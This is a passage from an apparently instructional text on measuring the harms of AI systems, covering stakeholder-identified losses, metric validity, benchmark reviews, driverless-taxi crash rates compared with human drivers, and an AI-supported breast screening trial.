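The list of losses goes well beyond the model's accuracy to include unnecessary antibiotics given to infants after a false alarm, and privacy, which an accuracy test would not measure. But two of the losses need more work before they could serve as attributes. "Quality" applies to every hazard, so it cannot help the hospital decide which to fix first unless someone defines levels of it. The analysis also puts unfair treatment of some groups of patients under quality, but it would be easier to see in its own row. Reputation is connected to all 11 hazards that threaten life or health, plus one more, so scoring it separately could count the same harm twice.

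The analysts list parents as stakeholders, but they relied on published articles and conversations with two people who had helped build the tool. This is a reasonable way to try out a method, but it means the list of harms reflects the analysts' guess about what parents value. A parent might add the distress of repeated false alarms, or finding out that a computer had prompted the treatment and nobody had mentioned it.

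The same authors' study of an automated insulin pump shows how analysts can notice a concern and still leave it out. It records that a patient's main caregiver wants to protect their own mental health, but none of the four losses on the final list mentions this. A caregiver who checked the draft would probably have noticed the omission.

### What people say about healthcare AI without prompting

Online discussions are another source of concerns, and they let people raise issues without researchers choosing the questions. For *Understanding Users' Security, Privacy, and Trust Concerns in Healthcare AI Systems*, Nayan, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected about 5.8 million posts and comments from 14 medical communities on Reddit, from January 2020 to March 2026. A keyword search found 11,981 discussions of healthcare AI. The researchers labelled 1,400 posts by hand and used them to train a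 classifier, which identified 6,514 posts about security, privacy or trust. They then used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to sort these by concern. It was 95% accurate on the main themes in 230 posts that people had already coded.

Human oversight came up in 31.6% of the posts and clinical safety in 29.6%, but only 1.7% were about personally identifiable information. That last figure understates patients' concern about privacy because the category is narrow. The three wider themes of collecting, using and keeping data together make up 35% of posts, compared with 46% for trust and responsible AI. Some of the posts about data use concern how developers train and validate medical models, so the share about privacy is below 35%, though still well above 1.7%.

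Human oversight, the most common concern, is a safeguard rather than a loss. Without it, patients could suffer two kinds of loss. One is injury from an error that no doctor caught, which belongs under health. The other is the loss of redress, which is not among the sepsis tool's five losses. People who ask "who will be liable for AI?" in their posts fear that an injured patient would have nobody to hold responsible. In other posts, people complain that insurers use AI to refuse treatment automatically. Such refusals can harm patients' health and finances.

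The number of posts about a harm is a poor guide to how much it matters, because discussion follows the news. After a leak of ChatGPT users' chat histories and billing details, posts about data privacy peaked at about 15 and fell back within weeks. Nayan and colleagues also describe some posters as resigned because they see the spread of healthcare AI as inevitable. People who think a loss is unavoidable may not bother to complain, which is another reason to interview them directly.

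### Combining analysis with deliberation

Interviews produce a list of concerns, but they do not establish which of the feared events could happen or how often. The 1996 National Academies report proposes an "analytic-deliberative process" that combines analysis with deliberation. Analysis means using rigorous, repeatable methods to answer factual questions. Deliberation means any process in which people discuss an issue, consider the evidence and try to persuade each other. The participants include scientists and officials as well as the people affected, and they don't have to reach a consensus.

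Discussion and analysis alternate. In the taxi example, residents might say that stalled cars could block ambulances. Engineers would then search the fleet's records for stalls and compare them with ambulance routes. If they found that most stalls occurred on two narrow streets near a hospital, the group could meet again and decide whether to treat delayed ambulances as a separate attribute or as part of safety. At Hanford, a former nuclear weapons site in Washington State, a working group with broad membership used discussion to change the analysis. It called for different studies of the land depending on whether people would later farm it.

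The report recommends deliberation at every step, starting before analysts decide what to study. It criticises agencies that ask for comments only when most of the work is complete. It says routine decisions may need little discussion if people agreed on the routine beforehand, so not everything requires a public meeting. It also acknowledges that the process can cost more, take longer and help those who benefit from delay. Little systematic evidence existed at the time about which methods worked, so the committee based its advice largely on individual cases and its members' experience.

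### Are the people consulted representative?

People who come to meetings or post on Reddit may differ from everyone else. A taxi drivers' association can send someone to every meeting, while a cleaner who walks home at night may never hear about them. This is a serious problem when deciding how much each harm matters, but less so when listing the harms, because one person is enough to reveal a missing harm.

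A representative sample can be a bad way to draw up the list of harms. If a share *p* of residents would raise a concern and the interviewer picks *n* residents at random, the chance that nobody raises it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Suppose wheelchair users make up 1% of residents and only they would mention that the taxis have no ramps. A random sample of 100 residents has a 37% chance of including no wheelchair users (0.99¹⁰⁰) and so missing the problem. If the interviewer instead finds five wheelchair users, each with a 60% chance of mentioning ramps, the chance of missing it falls to 1% (0.4⁵).

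This approach still depends on the analyst knowing which groups to look for. The National Academies report suggests paying for travel or expert help so that people with fewer resources can take part. The mix of participants matters much more for ranking the harms than for listing them, whether the assessors use a survey or a group method such as Carnegie Mellon University's.

The psychometric studies are also somewhat reassuring. Members of the League of Women Voters and their husbands were not typical Americans, but Fox-Glassman and Weber found that a more varied group ranked the risks in almost the same order 35 years later. That result covers 30 familiar activities in one country and may not hold for a new AI system.

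### What if their fears are mistaken?

People make large errors when they estimate risk. In one study that Slovic and colleagues review, researchers told participants that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 Americans a year and asked them to estimate the deaths from 40 other causes. Participants thought accidents killed about as many people as diseases, but diseases killed about 15 times as many. They also wrongly thought homicide killed more people than diabetes. Dramatic deaths are easier to remember, so they seem more frequent.

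These are errors about how often a harm occurs, so analysts can correct them when they estimate its likelihood, without removing the harm from the list. A resident who believes that driverless taxis kill 50 people a year, when the true figure is two, is still right that deaths matter. Experts also make mistakes when they have to go beyond their data. Slovic and colleagues describe seven internationally known engineers who estimated how high an embankment could rise before the clay beneath it failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the answer, and all seven ranges missed it.

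A mistaken belief does affect the list when the feared event cannot happen. Suppose residents think the taxis record their conversations, but the taxis have no microphones. The analyst can show them the hardware and leave recorded speech out of the privacy estimate. Some residents may not be convinced, since people tend to dismiss evidence against their strong beliefs. Even though no taxi has recorded them, they lose something if they start avoiding the street, and that loss belongs under harm to the community, along with the anger and alarm that Peter Sandman calls outrage.

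## Choosing and testing a metric for each attribute

Once the people involved agree on a list of attributes, the assessor has to choose a metric for each one and test whether it measures the right thing.

### Five criteria for a good metric

Keeney and Gregory list five properties of a good metric, and Franco and Montibeller explain what each involves. An unambiguous metric has a clear link between each value and the consequence it describes. A comprehensive metric covers the full range of consequences the options could have, and a direct one describes those consequences themselves instead of something that leads to them. A metric is operational if assessors can get the data in practice and weigh a change in the metric against changes on other attributes. It is understandable if decision-makers can grasp what its values mean and explain them to others.

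Suppose a city wants to track pedestrian safety around a new driverless taxi fleet, which will drive 5 million miles in its first year. The table applies the criteria to three candidate metrics.

| Criterion | Pedestrian deaths per 100 million miles | Pedestrians killed or taken to hospital per million miles | Share of pedestrians the software misses in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unambiguous | Yes, once the city decides how soon after a crash a death must occur | Mostly | Only if testers define a "miss" |
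| Comprehensive | No, it omits injuries | Mostly, but it omits minor injuries | No, it omits collisions with other causes |
| Direct | Yes | Yes | No |
| Operational | Not for a small fleet | Yes, if hospitals share their records | The data are easy to get, but trade-offs are hard |
| Understandable | Yes | Yes | Easy to misread |

Deaths are the worst outcome, but a small fleet causes too few to be a useful measure in its first year. If the taxis kill one pedestrian per 100 million miles, this fleet has a 95% chance of killing nobody that year. A fleet twice as dangerous would still have a 90% chance, so the city could learn almost nothing from a year without deaths. Hospital cases are more common. If the usual rate is one per million miles, the city can expect about 5 in the first year, or 10 if the fleet is twice as dangerous.

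The test result is easy to obtain, but a council could not use it to decide how much to pay for an improvement. Cutting misses from 0.2% to 0.1% might prevent ten injuries a year or none, depending on how often the car's other systems would have avoided the collision anyway. The city would do best to use the hospital metric and list deaths separately, because the combined count treats a broken wrist and a death alike. The test result is still useful before the launch, when there are no injuries to count.

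### Reliability and construct validity

A metric that looks sensible on these criteria can still measure the wrong thing. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) argue that many harms from automated systems come from a mismatch between what designers wanted to measure and the number they used for it. They recommend testing for such mismatches by checking a metric's reliability and construct validity, as social scientists do.

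A reliable metric gives about the same result when nothing relevant has changed. One New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience scored 6 out of 100 on a statistical measure of teacher effectiveness and 96 the following year, although the quality of someone's teaching is very unlikely to change that much in a year. The UK's Universal Credit benefits system had a similar fault. It calculated monthly income over a period that began on the date of a person's claim, so someone paid £1,000 on 30 March and £1,000 on 29 April could appear to have earned £2,000 in one month. The developers might have noticed this if they had checked whether moving the start date changed the result. An assessor can test a taxi fleet's injury rate in the same way, by comparing calendar years with years that begin in July.

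Construct validity is a matter of degree, and Jacobs and Wallach describe seven kinds of evidence for it. One of their examples is software that US healthcare organisations use to choose patients for extra-care programmes. The programmes are meant for patients with the greatest needs, but many of the systems measure need by the predicted cost of a patient's care.

This metric has face validity, meaning its results look plausible, because sicker patients generally cost more. Its content validity is weaker, because a metric should capture the whole idea and nothing else, and cost also depends on whether a patient can get care. A metric has discriminant validity if it does not track things it has no reason to track. Obermeyer and colleagues, whose study Jacobs and Wallach discuss, found that only 18% of the patients one system selected were Black, although racial gaps in health would suggest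 a larger share. A metric has predictive validity if it predicts related facts that its designers did not build into it, but here Black and white patients with similar predicted costs did not have similar health. Consequential validity concerns the effects of using a metric, and using this one made the racial gap in health worse.

The other two kinds of evidence are convergent validity, or agreement with metrics that researchers have already validated, and hypothesis validity, or agreement with well-supported views about the attribute. For example, a metric of social status has some hypothesis validity if people who score lower on it tend to have worse health.

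Jacobs and Wallach then apply these ideas to fairness. COMPAS, a tool made by Northpointe, scores US defendants on their risk of reoffending. Angwin and colleagues showed that it wrongly rated Black defendants high risk more often than white defendants, and wrongly rated white defendants low risk more often. Northpointe replied that COMPAS was fair because a high score meant the same probability of reoffending for both groups. Other researchers then proved that a tool like COMPAS cannot meet both standards when the two groups reoffend at different rates.

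According to Jacobs and Wallach, the two sides disagreed about what fairness is, although they seemed to be arguing about how to calculate it. More data could not settle that dispute, because it is about whether it matters more that errors are equal across groups or that scores mean the same thing for each group. An assessor should put that question to the people affected in plain words before choosing a formula.

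The COMPAS tool defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years, which includes false arrests and leaves out crimes that lead to no arrest. Its scores would probably agree with those of other tools that rely on arrests, but this agreement would not show that any of them measured crime.

### When a proxy improves and the harm grows

A proxy such as hard braking can improve while people become less safe. The cost of care, used as a proxy for medical need, has the same problem. A patient who can no longer get to a doctor costs less to treat, so the metric would show their needs falling while their health got worse.

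Complaints have the same weakness, because the number of complaints equals the number of harmful events multiplied by the share that people report. In an invented example, driverless taxis block residents' driveways 200 times in one year, and residents complain about 80 (40%) of these events. The company then replaces its telephone line with a long online form. The next year the taxis block driveways 300 times, an increase of 50%, but residents complain about only 20% of the events, so the proxy falls by 25%, to 60 complaints.

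The assessor could detect under-reporting by asking a random sample of residents how often a taxi blocked their drive and whether they complained. If the survey shows that residents report one event in five, 60 complaints imply about 300 events. The survey costs money, but without it the assessor can't tell whether a fall in complaints means that taxis blocked fewer drives or that residents reported fewer of the events.

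### What reviews of AI metrics have found

Rismani and colleagues collected 791 measures from 257 computing papers on whether AI systems follow ethical principles. They sorted the measures by principle and by the part of the system each measure assesses.

| Principle | Measures | Share of all measures | Part of the system most often assessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 367 | 46.4% | Model or output (87.5% of these measures) |
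| Transparency | 167 | 21.1% | Model or output (67.7%) |
| Privacy | 112 | 14.2% | Data or input (63.4%) |
| Trust | 84 | 10.6% | Users' interaction with the output (96.4%) |
| Seven others, including dignity and sustainability | 79 | 10.0% | Users' interaction with the output (62.0%) |

Some measures belong to more than one principle, so the rows add up to more than 791. The first four principles account for about 90% of the measures. Of all the measures, 57.3% assess the model, 42.6% its output, 25.4% how users interact with the output, and 16.2% the data. These categories also overlap.

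Few measures capture how the parts of a system affect each other. MARS-Gym, a framework for testing recommendation software, is an exception because it traces how sensitive user information influences the model's decisions and then its output. Such interactions matter for a taxi service, where a detector that recognises a pedestrian half a second late may do no harm if the car has strong brakes and the road is dry, but may kill someone if the road is wet.

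Only 26.9% of the measures came with a criterion for interpreting the result, and few of the papers that gave a criterion discussed what threshold would be appropriate. One criterion was that good explanations should be sparse, which leaves assessors to decide how sparse. None of the papers discussed how its measures could support long-term monitoring, although a few tracked energy use or carbon emissions over time. None of the measures covered economic, cultural or political harm to society as a whole.

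The review has limits that matter for a taxi service. It covered AI systems without a physical body, so it leaves out driverless cars and their crash statistics. It also concentrated on computing research, so it probably missed economists' measures of job losses. The database search covered January 2017 to August 2023, and the researchers stopped collecting papers in February 2024.

Later reviews deal mostly with benchmarks, and they find similar problems. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or only on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels. About 68% test single exchanges with a model, although people often use AI in longer conversations. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites a review of 84 academic and industry papers in which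 83% of the evaluations covered technical performance, 30% covered effects on people or people's judgements, and 15% covered both. *Measuring what Matters: Construct Validity in Large Language Model Benchmarks* (Bean et al., 2025) reviewed 445 articles and provides a checklist for benchmark designers.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested construct validity. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was meant to measure, such as reasoning, bias or refusal of harmful requests. They then checked whether benchmarks for the same concept ranked the models in a similar order. For safety concepts, the rankings often agreed only weakly.

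Two benchmarks may measure different but legitimate kinds of bias, so weak agreement between them does not prove that either is bad. The result for BBQ-accuracy, a common measure of bias, is more worrying because its rankings matched those from reasoning benchmarks more closely than those from other bias benchmarks. A developer could therefore improve a model's score by making it better at reasoning, without reducing its bias. Yet Desai and colleagues report that BBQ-accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new commercial model.

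### Obstacles to measurement and newer guidance

Some of these faults come from poor design, but AI risk is also hard to measure. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) lists seven obstacles, which the table illustrates with invented examples.

| NIST's obstacle | Example from a taxi service |
|---|---|
| Software, hardware and data from third parties | A supplier will not disclose how it tested its pedestrian detector |
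| Emergent risks | Pedestrians start stepping into the road because they expect the taxis to stop |
| Lack of reliable metrics | Two auditors define "disruption" differently and reach opposite conclusions |
| Different stages of the system's life | An update changes how the cars brake after the safety audit |
| Real-world settings | The test track has no parked vans for children to run out from behind |
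| Inscrutability | Engineers cannot find out why the software missed a cyclist |
| Lack of a human baseline | Nobody knows the injury rate of human taxi drivers on the same streets |

NIST adds that being unable to measure a risk properly does not show that the risk is high or low. The assessor should record such a risk as "not measured" rather than zero, because a zero would make the service with the worst records look like the safest.

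Early proposals for quantitative assessment addressed only some of these obstacles. In *Quantitative AI Risk Assessments*, Piorkowski, Hind and Richards (2022) noted that assessors already had more than 70 fairness metrics to choose from, and proposed five properties for judging between metrics. A metric should be reliable, valid, significant (a difference in its value reflects a meaningful difference in risk), applicable to different types of model, and monotonic (it improves when the system improves on that risk). The number of complaints is not monotonic, because a company that starts answering its phone may receive more of them. The paper added that readers should be able to understand a score that combines several metrics and see how each one contributed, and that the calculation should reflect the context of use.

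These requirements are sensible, but Piorkowski and colleagues considered only metrics that an assessor can calculate from a model and its data. Such metrics suit a company inspecting a model it has bought, but they do not count the people whom the finished system injures or overcharges.

Newer guidance does more to relate test results to real use. For each kind of harmful request, *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* recommends multiplying the share of test requests that a model answers by that kind's share of real requests. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, answered 2.2% of test requests about self-harm and 4.9% of hateful ones. In a collection of real chatbot conversations, 5 in every 10,000 requests were about self-harm and 14 were hateful. Multiplying gives about 11 answered self-harm requests and 69 answered hateful requests per million, so a twofold difference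 in the test becomes a sixfold difference in estimated exposure. This estimate assumes that the model answers real requests at the same rate as test requests, and it counts answers, which may not harm anyone.

The number of users can matter even more. In a trial benchmark from the same paper, gpt-5.6-sol and claude-sonnet-5 both gave inadequate responses 12.5% of the time in scenarios about teenagers' suicide attempts. The estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times higher for gpt-5.6-sol, mainly because its platform had an estimated 59% share of use, against 3% for claude-sonnet-5's. These are rough estimates of exposure, not counts of observed injuries, but they would help a health agency decide which company to contact first, which the failure rates alone would not.

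*The Quest for Reliable Metrics of Responsible AI* (2025) suggests five questions about a metric's mathematics: which inputs make it invalid, what its range means, what produces its lowest and highest values, how sensitive it is to small changes, and whether it leads to the same conclusion as an existing metric. For example, disparate impact, the bank's approval ratio, has no value if the bank refuses everyone in the advantaged group, because the calculation would divide by zero. The ratio is also very sensitive to small changes when a group is small. If the bank approves 60% of the advantaged group and 4 of 10 applicants from the other, the ratio is 0.67 and the bank fails the 80% test. One more approval from the smaller group would raise the ratio to 0.83, and the bank would pass.

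A metric can also improve for reasons unrelated to its purpose. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that AI tools can raise people's scores by making their work longer or more fluent, without improving their skill.

*Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective* (Murphy and Matthews, 2026) addresses developers' incentive to rate risks as low, since a high rating can delay a launch or require costly safeguards. It proposes replacing general guesses about likelihood and impact with 64 factors that someone else can check, such as the number of past security incidents. This makes convenient guesses harder to hide. But many of the factors are also proxies. For example, one factor is the depth of a system's documentation, which a team can increase without making the system safer.

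### A form for each metric

In *Operationalizing AI Guidance*, Crichton, Reddy and Ji (2026) say that AI guidance documents set many high-level goals but give few details about how to meet them. They describe earlier work that condensed 7,741 recommendations from 52 such documents into 258. An assessor can start by filling in a short form for each metric. The form's first row follows *Purpose, Subject, and Consumer*, a comment on healthcare quality that advises organisations not to adopt a measure unless they can say what it is for, whom it evaluates and who will use it. The example entries are invented.

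| Field | What to write | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The attribute, the system and who will use the result | Safety of pedestrians near the taxi fleet; the city council will use it when renewing the licence |
| Unit | What the metric counts, and per what | Pedestrians killed or taken to hospital per million miles |
| Population | Who counts, and who does not | Everyone on foot or in a wheelchair; cyclists have a separate form |
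| Period | Dates and software versions | January to December, with separate figures for each major software version |
| Data source | Who collects the data, and what they miss | Hospital and police records; they miss people who do not seek treatment |
| Uncertainty | A range as well as a single figure | 5 cases in 5 million miles, a rate of 1.0 (95% interval: 0.3 to 2.3) |
| Threshold | The value that triggers action, and the action | 10 cases in a year; the council orders an investigation |
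| Who could game it | Who benefits from a better figure, and how they could get one | The taxi company, by adding miles on roads without pedestrians |

Where the law does not set a threshold, the council has to decide which mistake it would rather risk. If cases occur independently, a fleet with the usual rate of one case per million miles would reach 10 cases in about 3% of years. But a fleet twice as dangerous would stay below 10 in 46% of years and not be investigated. Lowering the threshold to 8 would cut that figure to 22%, but the council would then investigate an ordinary fleet in 13% of years. The lower threshold is probably better here because an investigation does much less harm than a series of injuries.

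The last row matters most when someone's income depends on the metric. Jacobs and Wallach report that after school districts began using test-based scores to make decisions about teachers' jobs, some schools manipulated the scores and teachers taught to the test. The taxi company could similarly halve its injury rate without making any street safer. If it drove another 5 million miles on motorways and injured no pedestrians there, it would have the same 5 cases over 10 million miles, and the rate would fall from 1.0 to 0.5 per million miles. The council can prevent this by counting only miles on streets where people walk and by getting the injury figures from hospitals instead of the company.

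## Measuring harm to health and safety

Health and safety are easier to measure than most attributes because deaths and injuries can be counted. Assessors still have to decide what to divide the counts by, and how to combine deaths with less severe harms, such as a broken wrist, in one measure.

### Counts, rates and weighted totals

The number of deaths and the death rate per mile can move in opposite directions. TRIP's *Addressing America's Traffic Safety Crisis* (2026) shows that US road deaths rose by 3%, from 35,484 in 2015 to 36,640 in 2025. Americans also drove 7% more miles, so deaths per 100 million miles fell from 1.15 to 1.10.

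A rate can mislead if its numerator and denominator cover different things. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) found that the number of incidents involving autonomous vehicles rose slightly over time while incidents per million miles fell, though neither trend was statistically significant. The incidents came from several places but the miles only from California, so an expansion into Texas could raise the rate even if no road became more dangerous.

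The choice of denominator can also reverse a ranking. In this invented example, driverless taxis travel empty for half their miles and average 1.2 people over the other half. Private cars average 1.5 people, including the driver.

| | Driverless taxis | Private cars |
|---|---|---|
| Injury crashes | 60 | 90 |
| Vehicle miles | 100 million | 100 million |
| Person miles | 60 million | 150 million |
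| Injury crashes per million vehicle miles | **0.6** | 0.9 |
| Injury crashes per million person miles | 1.0 | **0.6** |

The taxis look safer than private cars per vehicle mile but less safe per person mile. The rate per vehicle mile matters to a pedestrian, because an empty taxi can hit her too. A city that expects taxis to replace private cars needs the rate per person mile, because moving the same number of people would put more vehicles on the road.

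Two crash rates are comparable only if their numerators count the same thing. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, explains on its safety page that US police recorded about 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles. Per million miles, that is 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles. A taxi company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so its rate should be compared with 3.3. Using 1.9 would make its fleet look more than 70% worse than it is.

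None of these rates separates a bruise from a lost leg. Assessors can deal with this by giving each injury a weight for its severity. Public health agencies often use the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), which represents one lost year of healthy life:

DALYs = (deaths × years of life remaining) + (injuries × disability weight × years the injury lasts)

The disability weight runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death. In a hypothetical example with invented weights and durations, Fleet E kills three elderly pedestrians and breaks 20 people's legs, while Fleet F kills one young adult and leaves four people with lasting brain injuries.

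| | Fleet E | Fleet F |
|---|---|---|
| Years lost to deaths | 3 × 15 = 45 | 1 × 50 = 50 |
| Years lost to injuries | 20 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 3 | 4 × 0.25 × 40 = 40 |
| **Total DALYs** | **48** | **90** |

Fleet E kills three times as many people, but Fleet F causes almost twice the loss in DALYs. If each person killed had lost 40 years of life, Fleet E would cause the larger loss, at 123 DALYs compared with 80 for Fleet F. Many people reject the idea that an older person's death is a smaller loss, so an assessor who uses DALYs should also report the number of deaths. Assessors should do the same when a total uses a monetary value for preventing a death.

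### How driverless taxis compare with human drivers

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company compares their crashes with police records for human drivers in the same areas, leaving out freeways. It gives more weight to human crash data from the districts where its taxis drive most. It also assumes that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, which raises the estimated injury crash rate for human drivers by almost half.

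*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study by Waymo staff, analysed 56.7 million miles of driving. The largest improvement over the human benchmark was at intersections, where the taxis had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles (95% interval: 87% to 99%).

*Rise of the machines*, a preprint by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), provides a more independent check. They work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers. They read the companies' crash reports for 2021 to 2024 and kept the crashes that a reasonable person would or might have reported to the police. They then compared Waymo's rate of such crashes with that of human drivers in the same urban areas, again excluding freeways.

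| Source and driverless miles | Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, 271.3 million | Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% (79% to 85%) |
| Waymo, 271.3 million | Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% (77% to 85%) |
| Waymo, 271.3 million | Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% (85% to 99%) |
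| Teoh and colleagues, about 50 million | Crash worth reporting to police | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% (60% to 75%) |
| Teoh and colleagues, about 50 million | Non-fatal injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% (68% to 89%) |

The intervals in Waymo's rows are approximate because they are calculated from the roughly 183, 80 and 3 crashes that its percentages imply, and they treat the human rates as exact. All the intervals allow for chance but not for a poorly chosen benchmark, which can matter more. For San Francisco, Waymo puts the human rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5. Much of the remaining difference probably comes from location, since Waymo gives more weight to busy districts and Teoh and colleagues average over the whole urban area. The taxis have 90% fewer injury crashes on Waymo's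 figures and 76% fewer on those of Teoh and colleagues, so anyone quoting the larger reduction should also describe the benchmark.

Waymo's cars are also newer than average. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study that tested whether this matters, using insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than the overall driving population and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models, so the age of the cars explains little of the gap.

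Empty cars are a bigger complication. Of the 64 Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, 31 involved a taxi with nobody inside. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared crashes involving several companies' driverless cars with crashes involving human drivers. Someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human ones. When the driverless car had someone in it, the figure was 44%. Empty cars therefore accounted for about 42% of the gap between the driverless and human injury figures.

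Whether to correct for empty taxis depends on who will use the measurement. A city benefits if fewer people are injured because fewer are in cars, but that doesn't make the ride safer for a passenger deciding whether to get in. Empty taxis cannot explain the whole improvement, because crashes with airbag deployments also fell by 82%, and airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car.

Small counts make some results unstable. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 1.19 times the human rate, but this estimate was based on three crashes, and its interval ran from 0.38 to 3.69. Using data from over five times as many miles, Waymo reports 9 crashes that injured cyclists, compared with about 65 expected for human drivers.

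The evidence is now strong that Waymo's taxis injure fewer people per mile than the average human driver on the city streets where they operate. That average includes drunk and distracted drivers, and nobody has the mileage data to calculate a comparable crash rate for sober, attentive ones. The results also don't apply to other companies, and they leave out harms such as public anger over the taxis.

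### What US crash reports capture and miss

Most of these studies rely on reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Under NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, a company must report a crash if its automated driving system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before it and at least one of the following occurred: someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, a vehicle needed towing, a car struck a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user, or property damage passed a certain level. The 30-second window covers cases in which the software hands control to a human just before impact.

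Companies do not have to report how many vehicles they run or how far they drive. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out that without such figures from other companies, nobody can tell how often their vehicles crash.

Changes in reporting rules can also look like changes in safety. Before June 2025, companies had to report even trivial contact. Teoh and colleagues judged that only 159 of 736 crashes, or 22%, might have been worth reporting to the police. NHTSA then added a damage threshold for minor crashes. For example, according to the law firm Sidley's summary, *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, a company no longer has to report a crash in which another vehicle hits its driverless car and causes less than $1,000 of damage, provided nothing more serious happens. An analyst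 comparing crash reports from 2024 and 2026 could mistake the effect of this change for better driving.

Towing is also an unreliable sign of serious damage in these reports, because companies tow cars that cannot resume driving themselves, even after a light knock. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the automated car was towed and 159 in which the other party's vehicle was. The companies also write the descriptions of their own crashes. Using a language model to read these descriptions, Jang identified only 7 of the 26 crashes in which the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had hit the other party.

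The rules are looser for driver-assistance systems, which steer and control speed while a human supervises. Their manufacturers may not hear about a crash unless the owner tells them. NHTSA warns that a manufacturer whose cars transmit more data may report more crashes simply because it learns of more.

### How many miles without a death?

Fatal crashes are so rare that even a large fleet of self-driving vehicles may have none for years. If a fleet kills *r* people per mile and the deaths are independent, the chance of no deaths in *N* miles is e^(−*rN*). This chance falls to 5% when *rN* is about 3, so a fleet with no deaths in *N* miles has a 95% upper confidence bound of about 3/*N* on its death rate. If human drivers kill 1.2 people per 100 million miles, the fleet needs 3 ÷ 1.2 × 100 million = 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe.

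The human rate has since fallen. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) puts it at 1.10 for 2025, which raises the requirement to about 273 million miles. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, from November 2026, gives 1.02 for the first half of 2026. The full-year figure is the better benchmark because death rates tend to be lower in the first half of the year. *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026*, from the National Safety Council (NSC), gives 1.12 for the same six months. The NSC counts deaths up to a year after a crash, while NHTSA counts them only up to 30 days.

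National rates also include freeways, where Waymo's taxis did not drive in these comparisons. On the more comparable roads that Teoh and colleagues studied, 4,895 human-driven vehicles were in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 vehicles per 100 million miles. This rate counts vehicles in fatal crashes instead of deaths, so a fleet's rate would have to be calculated the same way to be comparable.

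| Human benchmark | Rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed with no deaths or fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Older round figure | 1.2 deaths | 250 million |
| NHTSA, 2025 | 1.10 deaths | 273 million |
| NHTSA, first half of 2026 | 1.02 deaths | 294 million |
| NSC, first half of 2026 | 1.12 deaths | 268 million |
| Comparable city roads, 2021 to 2024 | 2.2 vehicles in fatal crashes | 136 million |

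Teoh and colleagues found no fatal Waymo crashes in about 50 million miles. The upper bound on the fatal crash rate is 6 per 100 million miles, nearly three times the human rate on those roads. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had a 33% chance of no fatal crashes over the same distance. Waymo has now driven 271.3 million miles, close to the 273 million needed, but it does not publish a separate figure for fatal crashes and considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant comparison.

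The test is also hard for a good fleet to pass. A fleet half as deadly as human drivers has a 22% chance of completing 273 million miles without a death. After one death, it would need about 431 million miles in total to meet the same standard, and after two, about 572 million. Software updates add another difficulty, because miles driven by an old version may be weak evidence of the new version's safety.

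Mistakes in this calculation can be large. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives an upper bound of 0.42 deaths per 100 million miles for a fleet with no deaths in 7.14 million miles, but the correct figure is 42. The error makes the fleet appear to be proven safer than human drivers, when its record shows almost nothing about its death rate.

### Diagnostic AI and patient outcomes

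Developers of medical AI can test accuracy much faster than a taxi company can count deaths. Sensitivity is the share of sick people a test identifies, and the false-alarm rate is the share of healthy people it wrongly flags. Suppose a model reads breast scans from 10,000 women, 60 of whom have cancer. With 80% sensitivity and a 1.5% false-alarm rate, it finds 48 cancers, misses 12 and wrongly flags 149 healthy women.

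These figures are proxies for what happens to patients. Finding a cancer early helps only if treatment works better then than it would have later. Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused symptoms, and finding those can harm a patient by leading to needless surgery.

Sweden's MASAI trial, whose final results appeared in *The Lancet* in January 2026, followed patients after the scan. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening in which AI marked suspicious areas and helped decide how many radiologists should read the scan. The main outcome was interval cancer, an often aggressive cancer that doctors diagnose after a clear scan and before the next one is due.

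| | AI-supported screening | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
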